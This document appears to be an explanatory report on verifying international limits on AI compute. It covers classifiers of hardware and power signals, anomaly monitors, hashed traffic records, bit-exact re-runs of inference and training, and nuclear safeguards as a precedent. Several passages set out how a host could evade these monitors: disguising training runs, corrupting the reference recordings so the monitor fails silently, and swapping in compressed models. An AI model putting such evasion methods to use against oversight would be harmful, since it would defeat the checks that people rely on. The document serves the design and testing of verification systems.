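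Disguising a training run makes it harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between designing new disguises and refitting the classifier. Once refitted with examples of a disguise, the classifier recognised every run that used that disguise. But when they left the hardest disguises out of the fitting, detection was only 43–87%. Disguised training was easier to detect when it was spread over several chips in one machine, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. A verifier can collect examples of known disguises, but a determined host would look for a new one.

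Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether the classifier would work on an unfamiliar type of chip. When they fitted it to data from eight types and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% each time. When they fitted it to a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%. The high accuracy after fitting to eight types suggests that a verifier with a varied collection of chips wouldn't need recordings from every model. All these results depend on the host being unable to falsify the counters.

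Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by using a probe outside the chip. They clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. Their 930 undisguised recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest labelled 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 55% for labelling every recording as training.

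Much slower sampling would probably be enough, which would make the equipment cheaper. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95%. Disguise lowered detection here too. Three of the four disguises they tried did not hinder detection once the forest was trained on examples of the others, but detection of the fourth ranged from 48% to 88%. An extra rule that checks for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

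These figures are weak evidence of how the classifier would handle work missing from the recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings resembled prefill and included no decoding. Kimpson later fitted two versions of their classifier to their published data and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip. The version fitted with disguised examples detected all three hidden training runs tested, but also labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The version fitted without them flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed one hidden run completely. This wasn't an exact replication, because Kimpson's equipment and settings were different and the refitted classifier reached 91% accuracy on the original data rather than 97%. But a verifier using a classifier developed elsewhere would face similar differences and wouldn't know beforehand which kind of error to expect.

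### One meter for a whole building

A probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, so a verifier might prefer one meter on the building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

In a large training run, the chips calculate together, exchange results, and start again about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving requests from many customers doesn't normally produce this pattern.

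The rhythm drifts as some chips slow down or overheat, which makes it hard to find by looking for one fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divide each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, they calculate how strongly each frequency stands out. A tracking program then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty × total frequency change) ÷ number of frames

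The penalty lets the path follow a slowly drifting rhythm but discourages jumps between unrelated peaks. If the best path's score exceeds a threshold, the program reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

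The meter can be fairly basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than about half a second. When Kimpson and colleagues used one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because each average covered a full cycle and hid the difference between its high and low phases. Nvidia's standard power reading would have the same weakness, since on most recent chips it is also a one-second average.

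A 1% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms a day for one building, or 72 over the example's 25 days of customer service. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by combining the evidence from successive windows into one decision about a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The strongest disguise they found hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. For nearly all the runs it missed, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

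Disguising the work also took more computation. In tests with a very small language model, it took 93% more to reach the same result. If that held at larger scale, a secret run that would otherwise take 10^25 operations would need about 1.9×10^25, which would increase the amount of compute missing from the host's accounts.

An alarm from the tracker is evidence of a regular rhythm rather than of training. Servers doing only prefill under steady demand could produce such a rhythm, as could a large batch of automated tests. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a slower rhythm caused by the chip's own power management. They suggest keeping a list of such rhythms for each facility, although a host that knew the list could try to match one of them.

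The larger weakness is the simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues took the training part of their simulation from a published model based on measurements. They designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against power measurements from real services. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore depends on an untested simulation of innocent activity.

### A monitor fitted only to declared work

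Kimpson tested the other approach, comparison with a reference recording, on one H200. A current probe recorded 23.4 hours of activity at about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time, all with a small language model of 168 million weights. Kimpson also recorded training, both undisguised and under five kinds of disguise, and non-AI work, but used none of these recordings to fit the monitor.

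The monitor uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the windows of declared work at random values of their measured features. A new window that resembles the declared work takes many splits to separate from the rest, whereas an unusual one separates quickly and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it. The monitor raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows score above that threshold.

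Kimpson tested the monitor on a day of recordings in which 188 training episodes, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, were hidden among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, not counting 47 episodes that began while an alarm from earlier activity was still on. In separate tests on five-second windows, it flagged at least 99.9% of training under each disguise.

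The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle, and the alarm came during idle time. It raised none in the 0.475 hours (28 minutes) of decode, which is too short a period to show that alarms are rare during decode. If alarms occur independently at a steady rate, seeing none in T hours gives a 95% confidence upper limit of about 3 ÷ T alarms an hour. For 0.475 hours, the limit is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. Kimpson would have needed about 72 hours of decode without an alarm to show that the true rate was below one a day.

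The margin between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. The flagging level was 0.629, and the lowest score in the hardest hidden run was 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the level from different selections of the same recordings, it varied from 0.545 to 0.641, always below the hidden run's lowest score. But a small change in the declared work or the instrument could remove the gap.

A high score means only that the work is unlike the declaration. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, which is correct if the agreement requires the host to declare everything. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model.

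For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to recordings of both training and declared work on the same chip. The classifier also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. The reference method did about as well, and its main advantage is that it needs no examples of training. It may thus catch disguises that nobody has thought of, provided they don't look like declared work.

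### Loud and silent failure

The monitor can be no more reliable than its reference. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which a faulty reference causes alarms during honest work, from silent ones, in which the monitor misses hidden training and raises no unusual alarms.

The two sets of declared recordings have different roles. The fitting recordings define what looks normal, and the threshold recordings determine how unusual a window must be before the monitor flags it. Leaving work out of one or both had very different effects:

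| Work in the fitting recordings | Work in the threshold recordings | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | Found all 188 | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | Already in alarm when 164 of 188 began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | Missed all 188 | None |

When both sets contained only decode, the monitor had no examples of idle time, so idle time triggered it almost continuously. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and make new recordings.

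Adding idle time only to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor fail without raising alarms. The idle windows still scored high because the monitor wasn't fitted to them. They made up half the threshold set, so the threshold, which only 5% of those windows exceeded, rose from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold and no longer caused an alarm. Prefill was also missing from the fitting recordings, but the higher threshold stopped the alarms that would have revealed this. A clerical mistake in sorting the recordings could cause the same failure without anyone cheating.

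A host could also corrupt the reference by training while the verifier records supposedly declared work. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows used to set the threshold. Training then made up 5% of the set, which was enough to move the threshold into the range of the training scores, and the monitor stopped detecting the hardest hidden run. Including training in the recordings used to fit the monitor had a similar effect, because the monitor then treated training as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor flagged no part of a full training run recorded on another day.

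The absence of alarms is weak evidence of honesty unless the verifier is confident that the monitor works. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a working monitor catches 99% of cheating hosts each quarter and never raises a false alarm. A quarter without alarms would then multiply the odds that the host is honest by 100. If there is a 30% chance that a cheating host has secretly disabled the monitor, the factor falls to about 3. Reducing that chance to 3% raises it to about 25.

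### Positive controls

A verifier can reduce this uncertainty with a positive control, which means openly running some training that should cause an alarm and checking that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of open training. The monitor that had failed silently because of the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have revealed the failure.

But an easy test can give false confidence. With 18 windows of training in the threshold set, the monitor missed the hardest hidden run but still flagged more than 99% of open training. Open training scores well above the flagging level, so detecting it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect something closer to declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends positive controls that resemble the hidden work the verifier wants to catch.

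This removes part of the method's advantage. The verifier can fit the monitor without examples of disguised training, but it needs such examples to check that the monitor works. It can't test for disguises it hasn't thought of. It also has to run the tests again whenever it changes the reference, because good results at the old flagging level may not hold at the new one.

The verifier also needs to run the opposite test, using declared work that it kept out of both sets of recordings. If the monitor flags that work, the reference is incomplete or out of date.

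### Making a reference that both sides can use

Kimpson recorded the reference from honest runs. A real verifier has to make its recordings on a chip that a possibly dishonest host controls, and Kimpson says the verifier needs to witness them in a way that prevents the host from training at the same time. For example, the verifier might load the declared model and software itself and control the machine until the recording ends. Kimpson did not test a procedure for meeting the witnessing requirement.

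Random selection, the proposed remedy for the golden warhead problem, helps only if some chips are free of hidden work. A state has a military reason to put real warheads on its missiles, but a host with a secret training run has no similar reason to keep any particular chip free of it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could run the declared work on similar chips in a cluster that it trusts and keeps physically secure. The host would then have no opportunity to train during the recording. But the chips might contain back doors, and the verifier's chips would have to produce signals close enough to those from the host's chips. Kimpson used the same chip for recording and monitoring, so the results don't show whether a reference recorded on one chip works for another.

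The verifier could also screen the recordings with a classifier before accepting them, much as inspectors might use an attribute check to support a template. Kimpson considers this possible but notes that one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier flagged all the honest prefill, so it would have rejected a good reference.

A reference recorded on one day may also fit the same kind of work less well on another. Kimpson made a short reference for each of three days, using 10 windows spread over about four minutes of decode. On average, these references flagged 11% of the rest of the run they came from and 29% of the same kind of declared work on the other days. They were much shorter than the main reference and used a different flagging rule, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the other results, but they suggest that one short visit isn't enough. The main reference, recorded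 over several days, flagged only 0.6% of decode windows on the test day.

The host may object to the verifier keeping detailed recordings, since measurements of electrical current can reveal a model's structure. Warhead templates have the same problem, and Yan and Glaser describe a proposed solution that avoids measuring the secret. The host loads detectors with the negative of the expected radiation image, −T. The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead, which adds the image T. A genuine warhead gives −T + T = 0, so the inspector sees a blank result and learns nothing about the design.

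The same subtraction would be hard to apply to a working chip, because the current in a chip that serves customers changes with every request, whereas a warhead should give nearly the same image each time. A more practical instrument might keep its recordings inside and release only alarms, but both sides would then have to trust it.

### What nobody has tested

These experiments used far less hardware than a frontier data centre has. Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with up to eight chips. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip, as did Kimpson, whose language model was thousands of times smaller than the largest in use. Kimpson's disguises also did not adapt to the monitor, and they left out the kind on which both classifiers had performed worst.

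Kimpson has not tried monitoring several chips with one probe. If each chip in the example cluster had its own probe, sampling at Kimpson's rate with two bytes per sample, the probes would produce about 690 terabytes of raw data a day. Equipment near the chips could reduce this to a few numbers per window, but somebody would still have to install and protect 20,000 probes.

A shared probe could make large training runs easier to detect and small ones harder. The combined swing in power draw of N chips grows in proportion to N if they change in step, but only with √N if they fluctuate independently. Suppose 100 chips in a row of 500 are training together while the other 400 serve customers independently, and each chip's power swings by one unit on average. The training swing would be 100 units against a background of about 20. With only 10 chips in training, it would be 10 units against about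 22. In real services, several chips often run one model together, so they don't all fluctuate independently, and measurements would be needed to find the smallest training run a shared probe could detect.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an outside meter, but do not yet have the equipment. Their measurements on a single A100 can't replace this, because a chip training alone doesn't pause to exchange results with others. The rhythm of training changed that chip's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Measurements in a real building would also show whether cooling, power supplies and ordinary customer demand hide this rhythm or produce a similar one.

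Kimpson's monitor and the building-wide tracker are also untested at distinguishing one large training run from another. In the example, declared training takes up 50 days, most of the quarter, and the host could use that time to train a different model from the one it declared.

Finally, a commercial host may serve many models and replace them often. The reference has to include all of them, under light and heavy demand. Suppose the host serves 30 models and the verifier records decode and prefill for each on four days, for about 14 minutes at a time, as in Kimpson's runs. That is 56 hours of witnessed recording, and each new model adds nearly two more. The monitor would also have to accept a much wider range of signals as normal, which would make hidden work harder to detect, and Kimpson's margin was already small with one model.

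## Re-running samples of declared work from sealed records

Power readings can show that a cluster is training a model, but not whether it is the declared model. To check this, the verifier can re-run random parts of the declared work and see whether the results match those recorded.

The host could cheat by writing false records once it knows which parts the verifier will check. An honest host worries about exposing the records, because they contain model weights, code and customers' messages. Researchers propose using commitments to address both problems.

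A commitment is the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different number, and there is no practical way to work back from the number to the data. The host can therefore give the verifier the number and keep the record. If the host alters the record before the test, it will no longer match the number, and the verifier can detect the change. A commitment doesn't show that the original record was true.

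### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would make such commitments for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya's system draft covers the rest of the process. Suppose that during the example cluster's 25 days of customer service, a customer asks the model to summarise a contract. The check would go like this:

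1. The request and the answer pass through a network tap on the cable. The tap divides the traffic into fixed groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and calculates a hash for each group.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The host receives a copy of the same signal, recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else went out.
3. The host stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job. It also notes the model, software and hardware that it used.
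4. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a closed facility inside the data centre.
5. The host supplies the original traffic for those hashes. Computers in the facility check that it gives the same hashes and fits the manifest.
6. The computers run the declared model on the customer's request and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. They check the job against the agreement, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
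8. If the computers reach the same verdict, the facility releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. When nothing is wrong, this might be just the list of hashes it checked.

If the host can't produce the original traffic, or the traffic gives a different hash, the host fails the check outright. A re-run that gives a different answer is less conclusive, since the host may have recorded the wrong software version. If the computers in the facility produce different results from one another, they release no verdict and the two sides investigate.

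The manifest is necessary because the tap can't detect where one answer ends and the next begins. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and the cluster sends an answer of 120 packets followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second, so the host has to retrieve both answers to reproduce that hash.

Very short messages need extra protection because the verifier could guess them. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try about 5×10^20 combinations in a month, enough to cover any sequence of three tokens, or about seven if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position. They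 recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or covering many packets with each hash.

The host might also try to hide data in the parts of the traffic that the tap doesn't hash, such as packet headers, or in the timing of packets. The device would therefore release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the free header fields with random numbers. To generate these, each side commits to its own numbers before either side reveals any, and the device combines them, so neither side can control the result.

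A tap on the outside cables is meant to make it very hard for the host to get the results of secret work out of the data centre. For a secretly trained model, those results are the weights. The tap can't stop the host from running secret work, and the host could still use the model inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues say other checks have to cover this risk, including accounting for the cluster's capacity. The design also assumes that nothing leaves by another route, such as a hidden cable or a radio signal.

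### Why capture and evaluation are separate

The tap handles all of the host's traffic, at full speed, for as long as the agreement lasts. Cankaya wants it to be so simple that nobody can reprogram it and there is almost nothing to attack. The evaluation facility can't be that simple, because it has to reassemble files, run large models and judge whether the work was allowed. But it handles only a small sample, and it can work slowly because no customer is waiting.

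Separating the two also lets the verifier recheck old records with better software, so a host hiding a violation would have to evade checks that nobody has written yet. If the agreement changes, the two sides can update the facility's software without changing the taps. But the host has to store its records for as long as the verifier may want to check them.

The facility would contain at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same data, and the facility would release a verdict only if they agreed. This redundancy replaces a chip that both sides trust, which Cankaya considers unachievable for rival states. The arrangement fails if all the computers have the same flaw, so they should share as little code and design as possible.

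A computer simple enough to secure is too slow to run a large model. In Cankaya's solution, the verifier's secure computer passes the inputs to an ordinary AI chip but withholds the answer that the host recorded, then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged chip could still return a wrong answer, but it couldn't fake a match because it wouldn't have the recorded answer.

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the monitored hardware. Storage seems to fit within these limits. For 100,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, costing about €22.5 million. They put this below 1% of the data centre's cost, even assuming a very wasteful format that uses 200 bytes per token.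 At the same rate, the example cluster's 25 days of customer service would need about 17 petabytes, or €310,000 of drives. At an assumed price of €25,000 per chip, that is 0.06% of the chips' total cost.

Calculating the hashes should also be cheap, since a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could keep up with the traffic from all 100,000 chips. These estimates leave out the guards, the shielding against radio signals and the closed facility, any of which could cost more than the drives.

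### Why a re-run may not match exactly

Running the same model on the same request can give a different answer, even if nobody has cheated. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

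An AI chip splits each large sum into parts and works on them simultaneously. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling at once. Different splits give slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same request 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

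Karvonen and colleagues avoid this divergence by giving the verifier's model the host's complete answer and checking each token. The model predicts each token from the host's preceding text, so an early difference doesn't carry over to later tokens. This is also three to five times faster than generating the answer again, because the chip can process all the tokens together.

The check also has to allow for deliberate randomness. A model gives each possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score before picking the highest. If the host declares the seed, the starting value from which the software calculates these random numbers, the verifier can reproduce them. It then measures

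gap = (score + random number for the verifier's token) − (score + random number for the host's token)

The gap is zero when both sides pick the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Otherwise it measures how much higher the verifier's model scored its own token than the other side's. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a tolerance. It sets this tolerance from honest runs on the chips and programs that the agreement allows.

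Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In one violation, the model's weights were compressed to 4 bits, which a host might do secretly because the compressed model needs less computing. They measured detection with a score called AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and counted only results with at most 1% false alarms. The score for the compressed model was above 0.999 after 300 tokens. A milder compression of only the model's working memory took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect in the two smaller models.

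This kind of substitution could free a lot of capacity. If a compressed model halved the time the example cluster needs for its 25 days of customer service (an assumed saving), the host could use the other 12.5 days for about 8.6×10^24 hidden operations at 40% utilisation. That is close to the EU threshold of 10^25.

A wider tolerance lets more deviations go undetected. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in the largest model from the averaged gap when the verifier used the same type of chip and software as the host, but not when they accepted answers from two types of chip as honest.

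Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inference usually needs no tolerance at all. In repeated runs on unmodified software, the results were identical down to the last bit as long as the conditions stayed the same. The only truly random differences came from a few programs that add up partial results in whatever order they happen to finish. If the host avoids such programs, the verifier needs to know five things to reproduce a result:

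- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the host divided the model among its chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips were handling together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. It exactly reproduced the calculations of a model with 4 billion weights, including 71 million intermediate values in one part of the model. The verifier therefore may not need the same chips as the host.

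Exact matching would also help with the utilisation problem in compute accounting. Software that is faster than the host admits often adds numbers in a different order, which produces different rounding errors. An exact comparison would detect these differences, which a check with a tolerance might accept. It would still miss faster software that added the numbers in the same order.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where hosts use many kinds of chip and software. This is probably right for customers checking a cloud company that tells them little about its systems. An agreement between states could oblige the host to record the five facts, and exact matching would then be the better standard. But Cankaya's program covers only Nvidia chips and has not yet reproduced the type of model most leading companies use, in which each token passes through only some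 of the weights.

Re-running a sample of requests takes little computing. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 requests of typical length, on a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, would take about 3.8×10^18 operations. One chip from the example cluster could do this in under three hours at 40% utilisation. Imitating the chips in software would be much slower, and would probably take at least 30 high-end processors a day.

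### Re-running parts of a training run

To check a declared training run, the verifier can start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the same data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating the whole run from new random weights wouldn't show whether the original was genuine, because two genuine runs that start from different weights end with different models.

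Proof-of-learning, a method proposed in 2021, works this way. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later researchers showed a cheater could produce records that passed the check using fewer resources than honest training requires.

SciCheck requires the trainer to commit to the saved copies at the end of each pass through the data, before a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. A separate statistical check compares the size and pattern of the changes in the weights with those in a reference run. Nguyen and colleagues tried both on honest, tampered and fabricated runs of small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Together, the checks rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network, and had F1 scores between 0.906 and 0.976. An F1 score combines the share of cheats caught with the share of alarms that were correct,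 and a perfect score is 1.

Made-up runs that copied the statistics of real training looked no more suspicious than honest runs, and only re-running exposed them. The number of segments to re-run is calculated the same way as the number of chips to sample.

The example host would need 14.5 of the 50 days to hide a run of 10^25 operations in its declared training time. If it did the declared work no faster than it claimed, it would have to fabricate 29% of its training records. A random sample of seven segments would then have a 91% chance of including a false one. If each segment is ten minutes of the cluster's work, a facility with 200 similar chips would need about five days to re-run all seven. But 200 chips are 1% of the cluster, so re-running training would use all of Cankaya's ideal budget.

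Running the full SciCheck procedure would take far too much computation at this scale, because the verifier has to train a reference model, which brings the total to 1.5–2.3 times that of one training run. The re-runs took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, so a verifier could keep them and leave out the statistical check.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested re-runs on much larger models. They used fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, and trained only a small set of added weights. Their re-runs of 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights matched the originals bit for bit. Besides the weights, they had to save other data, including the running averages that guide each update, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. In a random check on a model with 7 billion weights, their prototype also rejected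 a false report of how much the weights had changed.

Some kinds of cheating leave very few false steps. If a host swaps in weights it trained elsewhere, only the step with the swap is false, because every later step follows correctly from the new weights. In a run of 200 steps, the verifier would have to check 180 to have a 90% chance of finding the swap.

Xia and colleagues try to catch false steps sooner by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual changes in the weights or in the model's error. In two tests with altered training settings, this cut the time for a complete check by 49% and 67% compared with random sampling. When cheating by skipping updates produced no unusual readings, the check took 38% longer. They chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, which a real verifier wouldn't know. A host that knows the selection rule would try to make its false steps look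 ordinary, so the verifier should keep much of the sample random.

Neither experiment comes close to training a leading model from scratch. To re-run training that used thousands of chips, the facility would have to add up the chips' results in the original order or accept results that match only within a tolerance. Some common training programs also add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, although slower or newer programs can avoid this. Training is also harder to record. Cankaya notes that the verifier would have to put the taps around the whole cluster or on the much faster cables between its chips, where recording a random part of the traffic may be the only practical option.

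### What the host has to reveal

The closed facility is an information barrier, a system that analyses secret data and releases only an agreed result. Arms-control researchers developed one such barrier, CIVET, for warhead inspections. It analyses readings from a radiation detector and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The two sides wrote its software together, and it runs on simple hardware that both can examine.

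A barrier for AI work would have to do much more than CIVET. It would hold model weights and customers' messages, run large programs, and accept new software whenever the rules changed. Cankaya thinks even a few bits leaked from it could matter, whereas a small leak from the main cluster might be tolerable. The facility may take up only a few racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. In Xia and colleagues' system, by contrast, the auditor sees the model and the data in full, which may suit a customer checking a contractor but not two rival states.

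Cankaya's alternative to the closed facility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about the secret inputs. Nobody working for the verifier would have to handle the host's data. But generating a proof for a single request to a model with 13 billion weights takes about 13 minutes on one A100. The proofs also work with whole numbers and can't yet reproduce a chip's rounding.

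An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, argues that an agreement should use both technology and institutions to separate evidence of compliance from secret information. Under this standard, it is not enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they happen to see, and the host must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's taps are designed to meet part of this standard, since the host receives a copy of everything they send. The article says it is conjecture whether any system could meet the standard against a hostile state.

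The article also objects that harmless-looking summaries can reveal a lot. A series of them may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and later reanalyse the stored data with better AI. After a few years of quarterly reports like the example host's declaration, a rival would know how long the company trains each model and roughly when to expect the next one.

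Even the hashes reveal changes in traffic, because their number rises and falls with it. The host could hide this by sending dummy data at quiet times, but that would require more storage. Less frequent or less detailed reports would also reveal less, but they would make timely warning harder. The best compromise is probably to keep detailed records sealed on site and release only what the rule requires, for instance whether any run passed the threshold.

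### Whether totals are enough

How much the host has to reveal depends on whether an agreement needs only totals, such as the number of operations in each training run, or whether the verifier must be able to identify every job.

The agreement that War on the Rocks discusses is close to the first kind. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations, so that neither is taken by surprise. A joint body would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. It would not need to see the models' outputs to customers, so each side would keep more of its secrets. But the article points out that inspectors might look beyond totals and ask about network traffic and the training work itself to confirm that a run stayed below the threshold.

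Cankaya expects totals to be insufficient, because a verifier can learn little from them about whether a host is following other rules that states might want. These rules could include a list of approved models, a ban on using AI for fraud, and a requirement that a model's written reasoning stay readable to humans. If the captured evidence can identify every job, the verifier can check any of these rules and add others later. Cankaya asks readers of the draft whether this is too ambitious.

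Cankaya is right about a ban on certain uses, since a forbidden request may need no more computing than a permitted one. Totals are the natural measure for a limit on large training runs, but the verifier can't simply accept the declared totals, because a host can inflate its declared work to cover hidden work. Re-running individual jobs is one of the few ways to find this out, so both kinds of agreement need records of individual jobs. A training limit is still the easier place to start, because the facility could check that the calculations are genuine without examining what customers asked for.

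### What exists so far

| Part of the system | What people have built or tested | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices on the German stock exchange's network | A version that rival states could both accept |
| Device that commits to all traffic | A simulation in software at about 39 million bits a second | Hardware for a typical data-centre cable, which carries 100 billion |
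| Re-running inference | Checks with a tolerance on models of up to 30 billion weights, and exact ones on 4 billion | Exact checks on the largest models and on other makers' chips |
| Re-running training | Exact repeats of fine-tuning on models of up to 14 billion weights | Full training runs on thousands of chips |
| Closed facility | Information barriers for warheads, such as CIVET | Any working version for AI |

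Cankaya and colleagues expect a first demonstration of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would need only one AI server, the device and a second server to do the checking. Specialists could then try to break it, which they can't do properly with a design on paper.

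## Finding facilities and chips that were never declared

A host could pass every check at the example cluster while training a forbidden model in another building. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material, chiefly the reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The fuel was where Iraq said it was. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq had installed electromagnetic separators, which use magnets to sort lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones, at Tarmiya and was building a second plant further north. It had also done undeclared work at Tuwaitha, on the same site as the buildings inspectors visited.

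Iraq's account of its fuel was accurate but incomplete, and counting the fuel more often would not have revealed the separators. The agency's routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997, the agency's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol to states' basic safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel (including research that uses no nuclear material), the factories that make key equipment such as centrifuge parts, its exports of such equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare these declarations with one another. If a factory has made 5,000 centrifuge rotors and the declared plants contain 2,000, the state has to explain where the rest are.

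The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which lets them visit places that routine inspections don't cover to look for undeclared material or settle a question. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to take environmental samples at other locations in the country.

To take such a sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth. A laboratory then looks for uranium or plutonium particles far too small to see and measures their isotopes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 20% shows that somebody enriched the uranium, though perhaps in another country. The particles can stay on walls and equipment for years. In 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The US government's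 *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board mentions undeclared locations in Iran where the agency had detected nuclear material.

Inspectors combine all this with outside information, such as satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. To decide where to look hardest, the IAEA works out how each state could obtain weapons material and estimates how long each route would take, using a model of an undeclared plant with standard processing times. It calls a route "near term" if it would take two years or less, and gives the highest detection goals to short routes and those involving the most sensitive material. A similar system for compute would need a much shorter timescale, because a hidden copy of the example cluster could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks.

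### Why only some states get the broader conclusion

Each year the agency reports its conclusion about each state. For a state with only the basic agreement, it can conclude at most that the declared material remained in peaceful use. For a state that also has the protocol, it can eventually conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which covers undeclared material too. The agency calls this the broader conclusion and draws it only if inspectors have found no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

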